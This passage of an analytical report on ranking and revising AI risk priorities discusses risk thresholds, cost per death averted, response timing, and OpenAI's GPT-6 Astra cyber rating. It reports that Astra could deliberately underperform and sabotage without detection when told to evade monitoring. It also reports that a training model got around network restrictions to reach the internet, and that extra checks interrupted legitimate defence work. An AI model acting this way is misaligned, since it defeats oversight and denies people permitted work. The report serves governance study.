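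Now suppose the model also attracts more attackers, and the number of attempts rises from 10 to 30. The yearly chance would be about 3% even if the model didn't make any single attempt more likely to succeed. The model could therefore stay below the capability threshold and still exceed the risk threshold. Most companies would be slow to notice, because ten of the twelve assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the company, such as attackers' abilities.

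Risk thresholds also let companies compare different dangers. A "high" capability in biology and a "high" capability in hacking may not carry the same expected harm, so a company that treats them alike may spend far too much on one of them. Koessler and colleagues point out that the same limit, set in expected deaths or dollar losses, can apply to both. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an alarming estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

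Developers' best argument for capability thresholds is that they can measure a model's capabilities by setting it tasks and counting how often it succeeds. The probability of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out and how well their targets have prepared, and governments often know more about both than developers do. Koessler and colleagues accept this argument and advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates become more reliable. They also warn that a strict limit on estimated risk would tempt companies to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate each step of an attack, so that none of them can easily bias the final figure.

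Critics reply that the tests are less reliable than they seem. The tests show only the minimum a model can do, and Caputo and colleagues note that they can also miss the dangers of a model with uneven skills. Such a model might do badly on most biology questions but excel at the step an attacker finds hardest. Many thresholds are also too vague to measure. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical thresholds, and some used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them.

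OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a rare exception. A model crosses it by producing a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. This can be measured, but only after AI has already been advancing five times as fast for months. For a risk that depends on a fast takeoff, a less exact threshold that gives earlier warning would be more useful.

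Caputo and colleagues reverse the order of preference. They would sort models by estimated risk where possible, then by scenarios, and by capabilities only if neither works. Their memo is a year newer, but it doesn't show that risk estimates have become reliable. Capability thresholds still seem better for deciding when to add safeguards to a particular model. They are a poor way to decide which of several risks deserves the most money, and a developer that uses them should publish at least a rough estimate of the harm expected at each threshold.

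A risk threshold, like a ranking, depends on how people divide up the risks. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and the blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the permitted total about the same. If they had instead split debris into two categories, each with its own limit of 30 in a million, they would have unintentionally permitted more risk.

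The period a limit covers also matters. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit companies' yearly planning, but Koessler and colleagues observe that it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. Gradual loss of control would take even longer.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the acceptable level of risk, because the public bears most of that risk. Other industries offer little guidance on what the level should be. Among the safety rules Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference.

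## Turning a ranking into decisions and revising it

The size of a risk doesn't show how much of it the next dollar would remove, so an official with a fixed budget can waste a lot of money by starting at the top of a ranking and working down. Spending on each risk in proportion to its expected harm can be just as wasteful for the same reason. Saeri and colleagues interpret the advice in ISO 31000 as supporting this proportional approach, though the standard also tells organisations to balance a measure's benefits against its cost and effort.

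### Harm averted per unit of cost

Suppose a government has $100 million to spend, and the best measure against each of its top two risks costs exactly that.

| Risk | Expected deaths over ten years | Reduction from the measure | Expected deaths averted | Cost per expected death averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 18,000 | 5% | 900 | About $111,000 |
| Second largest | 12,000 | 50% | 6,000 | About $17,000 |

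The second-largest risk should get the money. If the government instead split the money in proportion to expected harm, and each measure's effect were proportional to its funding, the government would avert only 2,940 deaths.

The best choice can change once the government has paid for the cheap measure. If another $100 million would cut the remaining 6,000 expected deaths by only 10%, it would avert 600. The next $100 million should then go to the largest risk, where it would avert 900.

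The ranking still matters, because no measure can avert more harm than the risk would cause. A very large risk with no good remedy may also justify paying for research. Suppose a $20 million project has a one-in-ten chance of finding a way to halve the largest risk for another $100 million. On average, the government would spend $30 million and avert 900 deaths, or about $33,000 per death averted, which is much cheaper than the existing measure against that risk. Real figures of this kind are scarce, and even the Delphi study's scenario with mitigations did not include their cost.

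### Matching the response to the speed of the harm

If the reaction margin is negative, a safeguard has to be in place before the triggering event. If the harm builds up over years, officials can monitor it and act when it reaches a level they agreed on in advance.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* divides responses along similar lines. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the report in November 2026. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Zeng wrote the report with colleagues at Chinese institutions, and the contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent.

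The report sorts situations by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how often the harm already happens, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm would reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly localised | Rapid response | Platforms share incident reports and warn people who may be affected |
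| Lower | Widespread and gradual | Long-term monitoring | Officials track effects by occupation and adjust training and job support |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment | Developers test for dangerous capabilities, restrict use and prepare for human takeover |
| Lower | Localised and easy to correct | Routine management | Staff review outputs and respond to user feedback |

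Likelihood is not a separate dimension in this scheme. Online fraud could count as urgent because it happens every day, while an unprecedented attack on a power grid could count as urgent because it would be over in hours. Anyone choosing between two risks in the same row would still need to estimate their probabilities. The World Internet Conference also sets no numerical limits and leaves out military uses of AI.

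For fast harms, planners have to measure how long the whole response takes. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. By November, a new control could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). If the August targets still applied, the full response could take about an hour, nearly all of it before anyone gave the order. That might be fast enough to interrupt a long intrusion, but only an automatic block could stop an agent from opening a confidential file.

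For slow harms, a useful trigger specifies an indicator, a level, who must act and what they must do. The level has to leave enough time for the response to work. Suppose workers' share of American national income fell from its current 60% or so by one percentage point a year, people permanently lost their influence at 45%, and new laws took ten years to work. The government would have to act by the time the share reached 55%. Nobody knows where the point of no return really is, so a cautious government might act at 57%. It should also agree on the response early, because companies profiting from the change would probably resist it later. The response has to suit the harm too, since retraining might help people find new jobs without restoring any political influence they had lost.

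### Acting when assessors disagree

Assessors may still disagree when officials have to commit the money. Suppose assessor A thinks sudden loss of control is the main danger, while assessor B is more worried about cyberattacks. The government can afford only one of three programmes. The table gives invented figures for the deaths each programme would be expected to avert.

| Programme | If A is right | If B is right | Average at even odds |
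|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling AI | 10,000 | 500 | 5,250 |
| Automatic defences for the grid | 1,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| Early detection of epidemics | 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,500 |

Epidemic detection does fairly well whichever assessor is right, though neither would choose it. A sensitivity test varies an uncertain input to see when the decision changes. Here, it shows that epidemic detection is the best choice if A has between a 29% and a 53% chance of being right. Officials who differ only over whether that chance is 35% or 50% can therefore agree to fund it.

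Officials who can't agree on any odds could compare how many more deaths they might have averted by choosing the best programme. At worst, control research would avert 6,500 fewer deaths than the best programme, grid defences 9,000 fewer and epidemic detection 4,000 fewer. Epidemic detection again ranks first because its largest possible shortfall is the smallest. However, this method gives an extreme view as much influence as a plausible one, so officials should exclude estimates that nobody can defend.

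The government could also pay for better information before deciding. At even odds, a perfect study would let it choose the right programme every time and avert 8,500 deaths on average, compared with 5,500 for epidemic detection. A study that identified the right assessor three times out of four would avert about 6,560 on average. But if that study used a tenth of the budget and a fifth of the available time, and the benefits fell in proportion, the average would drop to about 4,725, so the government would do better to fund epidemic detection immediately.

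Letting outsiders examine a developer's systems is one way to get better information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo, for instance, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Such findings help with a decision only if they could change it, so OpenAI should ideally state beforehand which results would make it stop a training run.

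### Precaution and its costs

Many people favour precaution when evidence is weak and the possible harm is irreversible. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reply that precautions also create risks, so a rule against taking risks can forbid every option, including doing nothing.

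Suppose a new AI model would save 20,000 lives a year by improving medicine, so delaying it by three months would lead to 5,000 more deaths. The developer would use the delay to build a safeguard against a catastrophe that would kill 1 million people. The delay would save lives on average if the safeguard reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. For extinction, counting only people now alive, a reduction of about 0.00006 percentage points would be enough. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely, so this calculation can't settle an argument about extinction. If the developer didn't use the three months to reduce the risk, the delay would mostly postpone the danger.

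Restricting access to AI can also weaken defences against AI-enabled attacks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that a specialised OpenAI model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. A search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, covered 948 potential problems and cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 each. Some security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits on access put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download other models and remove the safeguards. Their argument is strongest when attackers already have tools that are nearly as good. If only the restricted model can find a flaw, the limits protect defenders too.

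A developer that pauses alone also risks losing ground to its rivals. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for industry-wide limits on AI capabilities, which developers could exceed only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Common limits would let all developers be cautious with less risk of falling behind, but they could also protect whichever company was ahead, so an independent body should help set them.

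### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has already had to act on a top rating. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

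On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It introduced stricter security, monitored all uses of Astra as an agent and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. After the attack on Hugging Face, it had also stopped some training for two weeks, so the possible Critical rating was not the only reason for the slowdown.

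OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had restarted its large training run four days earlier. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get access within days.

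The rating affected how OpenAI developed Astra and who could use all of its abilities. Initially, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defence. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

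But the rating did not prevent the release, which came 27 days after the first announcement. Development that met the new controls could also continue. Whether that was consistent with the framework depends on when OpenAI specified its standard for Critical safeguards. The company described new controls on 7 August, but on 18 August it was still planning to revise the framework to bring them together. A dated, published standard would have let outsiders check whether OpenAI set the rule before deciding that its own work complied.

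The rating also covered only cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra respected security restrictions better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. This is a serious problem for future ratings, which developers base largely on tests. None of OpenAI's announcements gave a probability of a catastrophic attack, so a government could not use the rating to compare Astra's cyber risk with, say, the risk of an epidemic.

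### When to review the ranking

If a capability measure doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews, the longest interval the EU's code allows. It grows about 2.8-fold between reviews six months apart and about 1.7-fold between reviews three months apart. An assessor who wants no more than one doubling between reviews has to do one at least every four months. Even then, if a review takes two months, the measure will have grown about 1.4-fold by the time it ends.

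Risk does not necessarily rise in proportion to capability. If an attack takes a skilled person 40 hours, a model's progress from one-hour to eight-hour tasks may hardly change the attack's likelihood, but a further eightfold increase to 64-hour tasks could change it enormously. The risk can also change while capability stays the same.

Reviews should therefore happen after important events as well as at scheduled times. On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns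 by trial and error. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

A government or developer could use the following triggers for an early review. Several come from OpenAI's framework and the World Internet Conference's report.

| Event | What to reassess first |
|---|---|
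| A model passes a test level linked to a scenario | Likelihood |
| A developer lets people download or retrain a dangerous model | Likelihood, especially the number of possible attackers |
| Organisations connect AI to a critical system | Severity and speed of onset |
| A safeguard fails, or models become harder to monitor | Likelihood and the share of harm that a response would avert |
| Several similar incidents happen, or one nearly causes a disaster | Likelihood and response times |
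| Forecasts of AI progress move by a year or more | All three scores |
| A defence improves substantially | Severity and the share of harm that a response would avert |

Counts of incidents are harder to use as triggers. According to the World Internet Conference, a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded about 4,600 AI incidents and hazards in 2025 and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. The monitor relies on media reports, so the total could rise just because journalists are paying more attention. Other incidents may never reach the press. ITPro reports that California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. Confidential reports to a regulator would probably give a better count.

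A review should be able to lower a risk's rank as well as raise it, or the list of urgent priorities will keep growing. Assessors can reasonably require stronger evidence for lowering a rank, because removing a safeguard too early could be much worse than keeping it for a few more months. They should keep the old scores and record why they changed them, so that readers can tell a change in the world from a corrected mistake. OpenAI (2026) keeps a similar log for Astra's safety document. Its 22 September entry corrects health-test results that a faulty setup had distorted.
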